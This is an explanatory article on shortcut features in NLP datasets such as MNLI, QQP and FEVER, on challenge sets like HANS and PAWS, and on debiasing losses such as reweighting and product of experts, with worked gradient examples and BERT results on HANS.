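# Does debiasing remove shortcut features in NLP models? Evidence on example reweighting, forgetting and minority examples

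## Dataset shortcuts and what it would mean to remove them

A language model can score well on a test of language understanding without learning the underlying task. If an easily detected feature of the training data tends to occur with one label, a model can lower its loss by detecting that feature, and testing on held-out data from the same source will not reveal the problem. Researchers call such a feature a dataset bias, an artifact, a spurious correlation or a shortcut. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes these features as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". In this literature, debiasing means training a model to use shortcuts less, not reducing social prejudice.

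Much of the work on debiasing language models uses three tasks, each of which takes a pair of texts as input. Natural language inference (NLI) asks whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The possible labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the usual dataset, MNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. One pair, labeled contradiction, has the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". Williams and colleagues took premises from ten genres of American English and asked crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. Only 387 people wrote the hypotheses, averaging more than a thousand each.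 People who write that many sentences to order fall into habits, which end up in the data. SNLI, an older dataset built on photo captions, was made in much the same way.

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" do. The standard dataset, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), contains over 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark suite that includes QQP, reports that 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases.

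Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information to tell. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built a dataset of the same name, with 185,445 claims, by having annotators extract claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them. For example, a sentence describing Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai.

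### Cues that give the label away

The best-known shortcut in NLI is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. The rule is therefore right about 89% of the time when it applies, but it applies to well under 1% of the training set. More generally, entailed pairs share more words on average than other pairs. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, measured overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in both. The average in MNLI is 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the rest. In QQP it is 0.51 for paraphrases and 0.34 for other pairs, while in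 FEVER the gap is small (0.19 against 0.15). Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, also found about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

Negation words predict contradiction, probably because negating a sentence is the quickest way to make it false. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues searched MNLI hypotheses for "not", "no", "doesn't", "don't", "never" and "any", and found at least one in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other examples. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that answered "contradiction" whenever one of these words appeared would be right about 60% of the time on those examples, compared with a third for guessing. While piloting FEVER, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators struggled to produce any negation beyond adding "not", so they changed the interface to highlight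 the word and discourage its use. Even so, the same six words appear in 16.4% of FEVER's refuted claims and 1.2% of its other claims. In QQP the difference is small, 6.2% against 4.0%.

Negation is one part of a broader shortcut, in which the second text, the hypothesis, predicts the label by itself. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier over words and word pairs, on hypotheses without their premises. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Besides negation, the features that helped predict labels in SNLI included generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" for entailment, and purpose clauses for neutral. Both kinds appear in the worked example that SNLI's instructions gave annotators.

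FEVER has the same weakness. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on claims without evidence and got 61.7%, where chance is 33.3%. With RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence. Pretraining may help a model recognize some false claims, but phrasing probably accounts for most of the effect. When Schuster and colleagues tested an older sentence encoder, it scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 88% of those of "failed to" are in refuted claims.

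The hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still relies on these cues, using "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to predict contradiction. Replacing crowdworkers with large language models does not help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data that large language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's data did better on another model's data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar cues.

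### Test sets on which the shortcut fails

In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that works on both. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, in which a known shortcut fails by design. The chance levels of the three main challenge sets are easy to misread.

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, targets word overlap in NLI. Its 30,000 pairs come from templates, and every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. Some hypotheses reorder those words, while others copy an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced") or a complete clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept"). Half the pairs are entailments, and HANS merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment, so random guessing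 scores 50%. A model that always predicts entailment when the words overlap also scores 50%, with 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the other, so the score on the non-entailed half is more informative than the overall score.

PAWS does the same for paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rearrange the words of a sentence into another fluent sentence, producing pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Human raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so for sentences from Wikipedia the team added pairs made by translating into German and back, which usually preserves it. They did not do this for the Quora sentences, and only 31.3% of the pairs in that part, PAWS-QQP, are paraphrases. A model that treats identical words as proof of a paraphrase should score about 31% on PAWS-QQP,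 and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" should score about 69%. A rise from 33% to 50% could therefore mean only that the model answers "paraphrase" less often.

FEVER-Symmetric is built so that the claim alone does not predict the label. For example, for the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its supporting evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim, that Roth is an American actor, and altered the evidence to support it. Crossing the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. A model that sees only the claim and chooses between these two labels therefore scores 50%. The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested on a version with 717 pairs, exactly three times 239, which suggests that it leaves out the originals. If so, the labels are no longer exactly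 balanced for each claim, and a model that judges by the claim alone could score below 50%.

A model can score badly on a challenge set for reasons other than the shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) trained a large RoBERTa model on MNLI in the ordinary way and tested it on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. The model got 56.2% of these pairs right in HANS and 93.6% in MNLI's held-out data. HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives and adverbs like "probably", so some of the errors may come from their unfamiliarity.

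### Majority and minority examples

McCoy and colleagues give two examples that differ only in who paid whom. In the first, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The overlap rule correctly predicts "entailment", which makes this a majority example. In the second, the hypothesis is the same but the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The words are the same, so the rule still predicts "entailment", which is now wrong. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "minority examples" for training examples like this one, which run counter to a shortcut. MNLI has a few real ones, such as the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

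An example belongs to the minority only with respect to a particular shortcut. "I don't care" does not entail "I care", so the pair breaks the overlap rule. A model could still label it correctly with another crude rule, that negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis means contradiction. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of their 261 exceptions have this form, so even fewer MNLI examples can teach a model that word order matters.

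Gururangan and colleagues point out that majority examples are individually correct, and that the problem is their proportion in the dataset. They also warn against deleting the easy examples. A model needs some of these to learn, for example, that a dog is an animal. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would also create a new shortcut, because the word would then predict the other two labels.

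### What "removed" could mean

Debiasing methods mostly work by giving majority examples less influence during training, or by training again on examples that a weak model fails to retain. Suppose such a method succeeds. It is not obvious what has then happened to the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write a classifier as *f*(*x*) = *F*(*R*(*x*)), where *R* turns the pair of texts into a vector, the representation, and *F* turns that vector into a label. This makes it possible to separate three claims that the word "removed" runs together:

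- The predictions no longer depend on the shortcut. This is a claim about reliance, and it concerns *f* as a whole. Challenge sets test it, with the reservations above.
- The representation no longer encodes the shortcut. The usual test is extractability: how easily a simple classifier, called a probe, can read the feature from *R*(*x*). For word overlap, the probe has to tell whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise.
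- The weights no longer carry the shortcut. A model may have stopped using overlap while its parameters still hold nearly everything needed to use it, so that a small change to the last layer would bring the behaviour back.

A model can stop relying on word overlap while still encoding it in its representation. For example, a representation *R* might contain just two numbers. The first is 1 if the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, and the second is 1 if the two sentences agree on who did what to whom. A last layer that uses only the first number answers "entailment" for both of the judge-and-actor pairs and gets one wrong, while a last layer that uses only the second gets both right. Changing the last layer to use the second number instead of the first completely ends the reliance on overlap. But *R* hasn't changed, so a probe can still read overlap from it without error, and changing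 the last layer back would restore the shortcut.

Real models seem to hold information that they do not use. McCoy and colleagues' BERT model got 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet the same pretrained BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, and McCoy and colleagues doubt that training on MNLI erased that ability. They conclude that the model most likely had the information and that the MNLI examples did not make clear how it bears on inference. In this case the model failed to use information that we would want it to use, but a model could also hold a shortcut feature without using it.

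Erasing the shortcut from the representation altogether is risky, even though *F* cannot use what *R* does not pass on. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) explain why in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. Work on fairness often removes a feature such as gender from a model's representations, on the view that the model should do without it, but the shortcuts in these datasets involve features "essential to the overall task, so they cannot simply be ignored".

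Joshi and colleagues define the distinction precisely using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were different, given that the feature is present and the example has the label in question. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce that label, given an example that has neither. A director's name in a film review is low on both, and a model loses nothing by ignoring it. The word "not" is necessary but far from sufficient. If the premise describes a sum that compounds over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But "not" does not produce a contradiction in every context. A model that could not represent the word could not tell the hypothesis with "not" from the one without it.

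They place word overlap in the same class, though their argument for it is less clear-cut. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment. But that replacement changes the meaning as well as the overlap, and another of their examples, "An actor paid the doctor", has lower overlap and is still entailed. The task probably requires matching words between the sentences rather than measuring how much they overlap. The worry about erasure still applies, because a representation that records which words match will tend to reveal how many do.

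Two questions therefore remain open for any debiasing method that raises scores on HANS, PAWS or FEVER-Symmetric. The first is whether the model has only stopped using the shortcut or has also stopped representing it. The second is whether the improvement comes from the few minority examples already in the training data.

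## How debiasing methods reduce the influence of easy examples

Most of the methods follow a two-stage procedure that Clark and colleagues described in 2019. The first stage trains a bias-only model, a classifier meant to do well on the training data by relying almost entirely on the shortcut. The second stage freezes that classifier and trains the main model on the same data, with a loss that depends on the bias-only model's predictions. If the bias-only model assigns high probability to the right answer, fitting that example lowers the main model's loss by less. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the bias-only model.

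*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives an example with two sentence pairs and a bias-only model that relies on negation words. For the premise "I love dogs" and the hypothesis "I don't love dogs", the model gives the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.8. For the premise "The bird is red" and the hypothesis "The bird is not green", it gives the correct label, entailment, a probability of only 0.1. Ordinary training counts the two pairs equally, and its loss does not mark the first correct guess as unreliable. A debiasing method shifts influence from the first pair to the second.

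### Where the bias-only model comes from

Researchers can pick the features by hand. For HANS, Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier on five measures of overlap: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, what percentage of them do, and the average and maximum distance between the word vectors of the two sentences' closest-matching words. They made the classifier split any probability it didn't give to entailment equally between neutral and contradiction, so it could only separate entailment from the other two labels.

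Another way to build a bias-only model is to hide part of the input. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson used the hypothesis alone for NLI and the claim alone for fact verification. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), He, Zha and Wang compared three bias-only models on MNLI, where always predicting the most common label gives 35.4% accuracy. A hypothesis-only BERT reached 52.5%, a classifier on hand-picked features 65.4%, and a classifier that sees both sentences but ignores word order 66.1%. He and colleagues point out that a bag of words carries a good deal of information about what a sentence could mean, so not all of the last classifier's accuracy comes from shortcuts.

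These approaches require someone to know the shortcut beforehand. Two papers from 2020 tried to avoid this requirement by using a model too weak to learn much beyond shortcuts. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, on all of MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT. They then categorized 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It had wrongly predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always with a negation word in the hypothesis, and wrongly predicted entailment in 51%, mostly where the premise and hypothesis shared five or more words. The small model therefore seems to have found both well-known shortcuts by itself, although long sentences can easily share five words, and the analysis could only confirm shortcuts that people already knew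 to look for.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, limited the data instead of the network because they expected a pretrained model to pick up surface patterns first. Their bias-only model is a copy of the main model trained on 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs (passes through the data), or on 500 QQP examples for four epochs. Across ten such models, accuracy on MNLI's held-out data ranged from 61% to 65%, apart from one run that did no better than chance. The models scored 79–85% on examples that an overlap-only classifier gets right and 56–59% on the others. The gap was similar when a hypothesis-only classifier split the examples, so the same weak model captures more than one shortcut. But 56–59% is also far above chance, so the model has learned something besides overlap, and some of that may be the task itself.

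Later variants obtain the bias-only model in other ways. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) derives it from the main model's shallow representations and trains both models together. *DBR* (2025) uses a one-layer network trained for a single epoch on 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

The bias-only model has to rely on shortcuts without learning much of the task itself. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a bias-only network of 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, which is worse than guessing. The larger network had presumably learned much of the task, and the main model learned to avoid its answers whether or not they were right.

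Down-weighting an example that the bias-only model gets right makes sense if the main model would have solved it by the same shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER and found that in around a third to a half of instances the bias-only model could not predict the main model's behavior. The two models also based their decisions on quite different parts of the input. The main model could therefore have learned the task properly from some of the examples that these methods suppress.

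### Reweighting and focal loss

Some notation makes the objectives easier to compare. Let *b*(*k*) be the probability that the frozen bias-only model gives to label *k*, let *p*(*k*) be the main model's probability, and let *y* be the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes the average of −log *p*(*y*). The reweighting objective of Clark and colleagues multiplies this by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

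loss = −(1 − *b*(*y*)) · log *p*(*y*)

In He's example, the dog pair gets a weight of 0.2 and the bird pair 0.9. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) also divides each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch, because small weights would otherwise shrink the training steps as well as shift the balance between examples.

The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raises the weight to a power:

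loss = −(1 − *b*(*y*))^γ · log *p*(*y*)

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the reweighting above. With γ = 2, the value used throughout, an example with *b*(*y*) = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its weight instead of a tenth.

*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a third possible weight, 1/*b*(*y*), under the name Inverse-Reweight. This weight has a different optimum from 1 − *b*(*y*), as the worked example below shows. More recently, *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses the weight exp(−λ*S*), which replaces *b*(*y*) with a score *S* computed from each example's gradients.

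### Product of experts

The other main objective leaves the examples' weights alone and changes the prediction that the loss scores. During training, the main model's probabilities are multiplied by the bias-only model's and rescaled to sum to one:

*q*(*k*) = *p*(*k*) · *b*(*k*) / Σⱼ *p*(*j*) · *b*(*j*)

loss = −log *q*(*y*)

Only the main model's parameters change. Since *b* already covers whatever the shortcut can predict, *p* has to supply the rest.

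Clark and colleagues justify this with a short derivation. Split an input into its shortcut features *s* and everything else, *r*, and assume that *s* and *r* are independent once the label is known. Then

P(*k* | *s*, *r*) ∝ P(*k* | *r*) · P(*s* | *k*, *r*) = P(*k* | *r*) · P(*s* | *k*) ∝ P(*k* | *r*) · P(*k* | *s*) / P(*k*)

The first step is Bayes' rule, the second uses the independence assumption, and the third is Bayes' rule again, leaving out P(*s*) because it is the same for every label. P(*k*) also drops out because MNLI's labels are about equally common. The bias-only model estimates P(*k* | *s*), so if the product of the two models matches P(*k* | *s*, *r*), the main model must be estimating P(*k* | *r*), the best prediction from everything except the shortcut. There is usually no way to separate a sentence pair from its word overlap, but this method does not require constructing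 *r*. The main model receives the whole input, and the loss alone pushes it to predict as if the shortcut were absent.

The independence assumption is strong. For word overlap, it would mean that entailed pairs with full overlap are otherwise just like entailed pairs without it. That is hard to believe, because a hypothesis that uses only the premise's words tends to involve different inferences from one that paraphrases the premise. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) instead trains a low-capacity and a high-capacity model together under a constraint that enforces independence.

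He and colleagues arrived at the same objective by another route. Their method, DRiFt, adds the two models' raw scores for each label and trains the main model to make the sum correct, so that it fits whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained (the residual). Exponentiating a sum of scores gives a product of probabilities, so fitting the residual and training a product of experts are the same thing. Their analysis splits the loss into two parts that depend on the main model:

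loss = −log *p*(*y*) + log Σₖ *b*(*k*) · *p*(*k*) + constant

The first part of the loss is the ordinary training loss. The second penalizes the main model for assigning probability to the same labels as the bias-only model. When the bias-only model is certain and correct, the two parts cancel and the main model learns nothing from the example. The second part is constant when the bias-only model assigns equal probability to every label, so training proceeds as usual.

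Sanh and colleagues also consider examples on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong. Suppose that, in a task with two labels, the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7% and the main model gives it 99.3%. In ordinary training, the gradient on the main model's score would be about 0.007, so the model would learn almost nothing more from the example. In the product of the two models, the correct label has a probability of 50%, and the gradient is 0.5. The main model therefore keeps learning from minority examples long after ordinary training would have stopped doing so.

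Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the main model and the bias-only model together instead of in two stages. If the two share an encoder, training the bias-only model would teach the encoder the shortcut, so they don't let the bias-only loss update any shared parameters.

### A worked example

Suppose the bias-only model cannot distinguish a group of training pairs from the judge-and-actor pairs described earlier, in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It gives each pair in the group a probability of 0.9 for entailment and 0.05 each for neutral and contradiction. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Of every 100 such pairs, 90 are then entailments (the majority examples), 5 are neutral and 5 are contradictions. Before training, the main model gives each label a probability of one third.

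Training changes the main model's score for each label in proportion to the negative gradient of the loss. In ordinary training, this negative gradient is 1 − *p* for the correct label and −*p* for each of the others. Reweighting multiplies these values by the example's weight, and product of experts replaces *p* with *q*. Because the main model's predictions are still uniform, *q* equals *b*. The table gives the negative gradients for entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order, with a neutral pair as the minority example.

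| Objective | Majority example | Minority example | Average over the 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.667, −0.333, −0.333 | −0.333, +0.667, −0.333 | +0.567, −0.283, −0.283 |
| Reweighting, 1 − *b*(*y*) | +0.067, −0.033, −0.033 | −0.317, +0.633, −0.317 | +0.028, −0.014, −0.014 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | +0.007, −0.003, −0.003 | −0.301, +0.602, −0.301 | −0.024, +0.012, +0.012 |
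| Product of experts | +0.100, −0.050, −0.050 | −0.900, +0.950, −0.050 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last column shows what a model would learn if overlap were its only input. Ordinary training pushes it strongly toward entailment. Under product of experts, the pushes from individual examples cancel exactly, so training on overlap alone doesn't lead the main model to favor any label. The individual pushes remain, so a feature that separates the 90 entailments from the other 10, such as who paid whom, still receives a consistent signal. The method is supposed to promote this feature.

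Reweighting nearly balances the majority and minority examples, but it does not fully cancel the push toward entailment. The 90 majority examples have a weight of 0.1 each, 9 in total, and the 10 minority examples have 0.95 each, 9.5 in total. Entailment therefore still makes up 9/18.5, or about 49%, of the weighted data, while neutral and contradiction make up about 26% each. After Ravichander and colleagues' normalization, the average push toward entailment is 0.153, a little over a quarter of the push in ordinary training. With two labels, the push cancels because 90 examples weighted 0.1 and 10 weighted 0.9 both total 9. Weights of 1 − *b*(*y*) therefore balance a paraphrase dataset such as QQP but not a three-label dataset such as MNLI. The effect on HANS depends on how neutral and contradiction are merged. Together they slightly outweigh entailment, but a model that picks its single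 most probable label would still predict "entailment".

Debiased focal loss overcorrects. With γ = 2, entailment falls to 9% of the weighted data, so a model can lower its loss by treating overlap as evidence against entailment. With two labels, a 90–10 split becomes exactly 10–90. A model trained this way could do very well on the non-entailed half of HANS without any improvement in language understanding.

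The weight 1/*b*(*y*) balances three labels, since 90 examples at 1.11 and 5 examples at 20 both total 100. Xiong and colleagues prove more generally that both this weighting and product of experts are optimal when the main model's probabilities are proportional to *P*(*k* | *x*)/*b*(*k*), where *P*(*k* | *x*) is the true probability of label *k* given the whole input. With inverse weights of 1.11 and 20, each minority example counts 18 times as much as a majority example, so one mislabeled pair can do a lot of damage.

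This cancelling depends on the bias-only model being well calibrated. Suppose it is overconfident and gives entailment 0.98 in a group where the true figure is still 90%. Dividing 0.90 by 0.98 and 0.05 by 0.01, then rescaling, gives the main model an optimal entailment probability of about 8%, given overlap alone. Product of experts then teaches the reversed shortcut too. Xiong and colleagues found that the bias-only models commonly used for MNLI and FEVER are poorly calibrated, and proved that beyond a certain threshold, more calibration error makes debiasing worse. They also showed, for two labels, that the debiased model departs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer more probability than the full input warrants. This would explain some of the accuracy that debiasing loses on ordinary test data. They propose recalibrating the bias-only model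 before using it.

Their result is hard to reconcile with the method of Utama and colleagues, who choose a weak model with accuracy of around 60% to 70% on unseen training examples and more than 90% of its predictions made at a confidence above 0.9. A model that meets both conditions is badly overconfident. Utama and colleagues want that confidence because it separates easy examples from hard ones more sharply. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank examples, but it means the argument that justifies the product no longer holds.

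Annealing softens the down-weighting of easy examples as training proceeds. It raises the bias-only probabilities to a power that falls steadily from 1 to 0.8 and then rescales them, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.83 by the end. If the power fell to 0, the bias-only model would become uniform and training would end as ordinary training. In tests, the challenge-set gains then disappeared. Sanh and colleagues use a simpler compromise, adding the ordinary loss back in with a weight of 0.3.

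*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reweights examples and, despite its title, uses no product of experts. It divides each example's loss by p^1.5, where p is the highest probability the bias-only model gives to any label, correct or not. In the group above, p is 0.9 for every pair, so majority and minority examples get the same weight and the balance between them stays at 90 to 10. The method gives less weight to examples on which the bias-only model is confident, including the confident mistakes that the other methods are designed to emphasize.

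### Letting the model decide how much to trust the shortcut

Product of experts trusts the bias-only model equally on every input. If the main model can tell that the shortcut is unreliable for some kinds of input, the independence assumption fails and the main model starts to compensate for the bias-only model's errors. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed the learned-mixin, which adds a gate *g*(*x*) to the product:

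*q* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) · log *b*)

*g*(*x*) = softplus(*w* · *h*), where softplus(*z*) = log(1 + *e*^*z*)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, *h* is the main model's last hidden layer for the input, and *w* is a vector learned along with the other parameters. Because softplus is always positive, the gate can reduce the bias-only model's influence toward zero but cannot reverse it. A gate of 1 gives the plain product.

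The extra freedom can undo the debiasing. The loss depends only on the combination of *p* and the gated *b*, so a sufficiently flexible main model can reach the same loss with any gate. One solution is to learn the shortcut in *p* and set *g* to zero, which is ordinary training. Xiong and colleagues note that the learned-mixin lacks the optimum that the plain product has, and Clark and colleagues observed the collapse on a question-answering task, where the gate averaged 0.13.

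Clark and colleagues countered this by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the entropy of softmax(*g*(*x*) · log *b*). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With the probabilities from the worked example, it is 1.10 when the gate is 0, 0.39 when the gate is 1 and 0.04 when the gate is 2, so a model can lower the penalty by opening the gate. The penalty keeps falling as the gate grows past 1, which exaggerates the bias-only model's confidence. In the question-answering task, the average gate rose to 5.16. The choice of constant therefore matters a great deal. They used values from 0.005 to 2, with 0.03 for HANS, and chose them by test-set performance because they had no suitable development data. They disclose this, but it makes the scores for this version somewhat inflated.

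### Lowering confidence instead of weight

All the objectives so far take training signal away from majority examples. In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych set out to avoid that loss with confidence regularization. They first train a teacher, a model of the same kind as the main model, in the ordinary way. Its probabilities *t*(*k*) then replace the correct labels as targets for the main model, after a rescaling that depends on how well the bias-only model did:

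target(*k*) = *t*(*k*)^(1 − *b*(*y*)) / Σⱼ *t*(*j*)^(1 − *b*(*y*))

loss = −Σₖ target(*k*) · log *p*(*k*)

Self-distillation trains a model on the outputs of a teacher model of the same design. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.98 to entailment and 0.01 to each of the other two labels. For a majority example with *b*(*y*) = 0.9, the target becomes 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. The main model still learns to prefer entailment, but with less confidence. For a minority example with *b*(*y*) = 0.05, the teacher's probabilities hardly change. The method has no constant to tune, which helps when there is no development set for the challenge data.

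The method can also pass the teacher's mistakes on to the main model, because the targets come from the teacher and the correct label enters the formula only through *b*(*y*). Suppose the teacher has absorbed the shortcut and gives 0.98 to entailment for a pair that is really neutral, so *b*(*y*) is low. The rescaling then barely changes the teacher's prediction, and the main model is trained to give the wrong answer a probability of about 97.5%. How often this happens depends on how well the teacher fits the minority examples in its own training data.

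### What these losses leave free

None of these objectives penalizes a model for encoding the shortcut. Each depends only on the main model's output probabilities, the bias-only model's probabilities and the label or teacher. In the earlier notation, *f*(*x*) = *F*(*R*(*x*)), they depend on *R* only through *f*. Two models with identical outputs therefore get the same loss, even if a probe could recover word overlap perfectly from one model's representations and not at all from the other's. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that work on these methods nevertheless tends to assume that better predictions on challenge sets reflect more robust features inside the model.

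Most researchers who developed these methods did not claim to do more than this. He et al. left the representation unchanged because, they argued, it is "not the features that are biased but their relation with the label". Karimi Mahabadi et al. shared the worry about erasure described earlier and rejected adversarial training, which tries to remove from the encoder whatever a hypothesis-only classifier can use. They noted that an earlier attempt had lowered accuracy on the harder part of SNLI. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the same position on newer language models, and its method blocks new reliance on an unwanted factor while preserving what pretraining stored about it.

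The debiasing losses discourage a model from using the shortcut during training, but they do not rule it out. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce the need to solve the easy examples. They write that training would ideally block the shortcut and make the model solve those examples by other means, but that this would require control over how it handles each one. If every input has one definite label, a model that answers all the training examples correctly is optimal under ordinary training, reweighting and product of experts. Such a model could still use overlap as its rule and memorize the exceptions.

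Other objectives do constrain the representation. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) first breaks the link between shortcut and label, by reweighting or by generating data, and then looks for a representation such that the shortcut adds no information about the label once the representation is known. This condition is still weaker than erasure, because a representation that contains the shortcut can satisfy it.

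Some debiasing losses encourage the main model to encode the shortcut. The learned-mixin computes its gate from the main model's last hidden layer, so that layer has to carry information about when the shortcut works. An overconfident bias-only model has a similar effect in a product of experts, since the main model can only shift its predictions away from entailment on high-overlap pairs if it can detect high overlap. The clearest case is confidence regularization. If the teacher assigns entailment a probability of 0.98 on two entailed pairs, the target for entailment is 0.44 for a pair with high overlap and *b*(*y*) = 0.9, but 0.93 for a pair with little overlap and *b*(*y*) = 0.3. To reproduce that difference, the main model has to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

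## Results on test sets where the shortcut fails

Debiasing losses act on a model's outputs, so the most direct check is whether those outputs improve on data where the shortcut gives wrong answers. Most published tests used BERT-base, which dates from 2018. The scores no longer reflect what language models can do, but they remain the main evidence on these methods, and papers from 2026 still use BERT-base.

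### BERT on HANS

Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI eight times with each method and tested every run on HANS. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The middle columns show the average separately for the half of HANS where the right answer is entailment and the half where it is not.

| Training | HANS average | Lowest and highest run | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | MNLI |
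|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 58.0–66.0 | 98.4 | 26.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 62.5–74.5 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 60.6–71.5 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 83.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 57.5–68.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 | 84.3 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 66.2 | 60.6–68.6 | 96.1 | 36.2 | 84.0 |

The runs overlap a good deal, and the worst reweighted model did worse than the best ordinary one. But averaged over eight runs each, the gain from reweighting is about 4.5 times its standard error and the gain from product of experts about 3.6 times, so luck is unlikely to explain either. The learned-mixin's gain of 1.6 points is barely larger than its standard error and could easily be noise, as could the 1.3-point difference between reweighting and product of experts.

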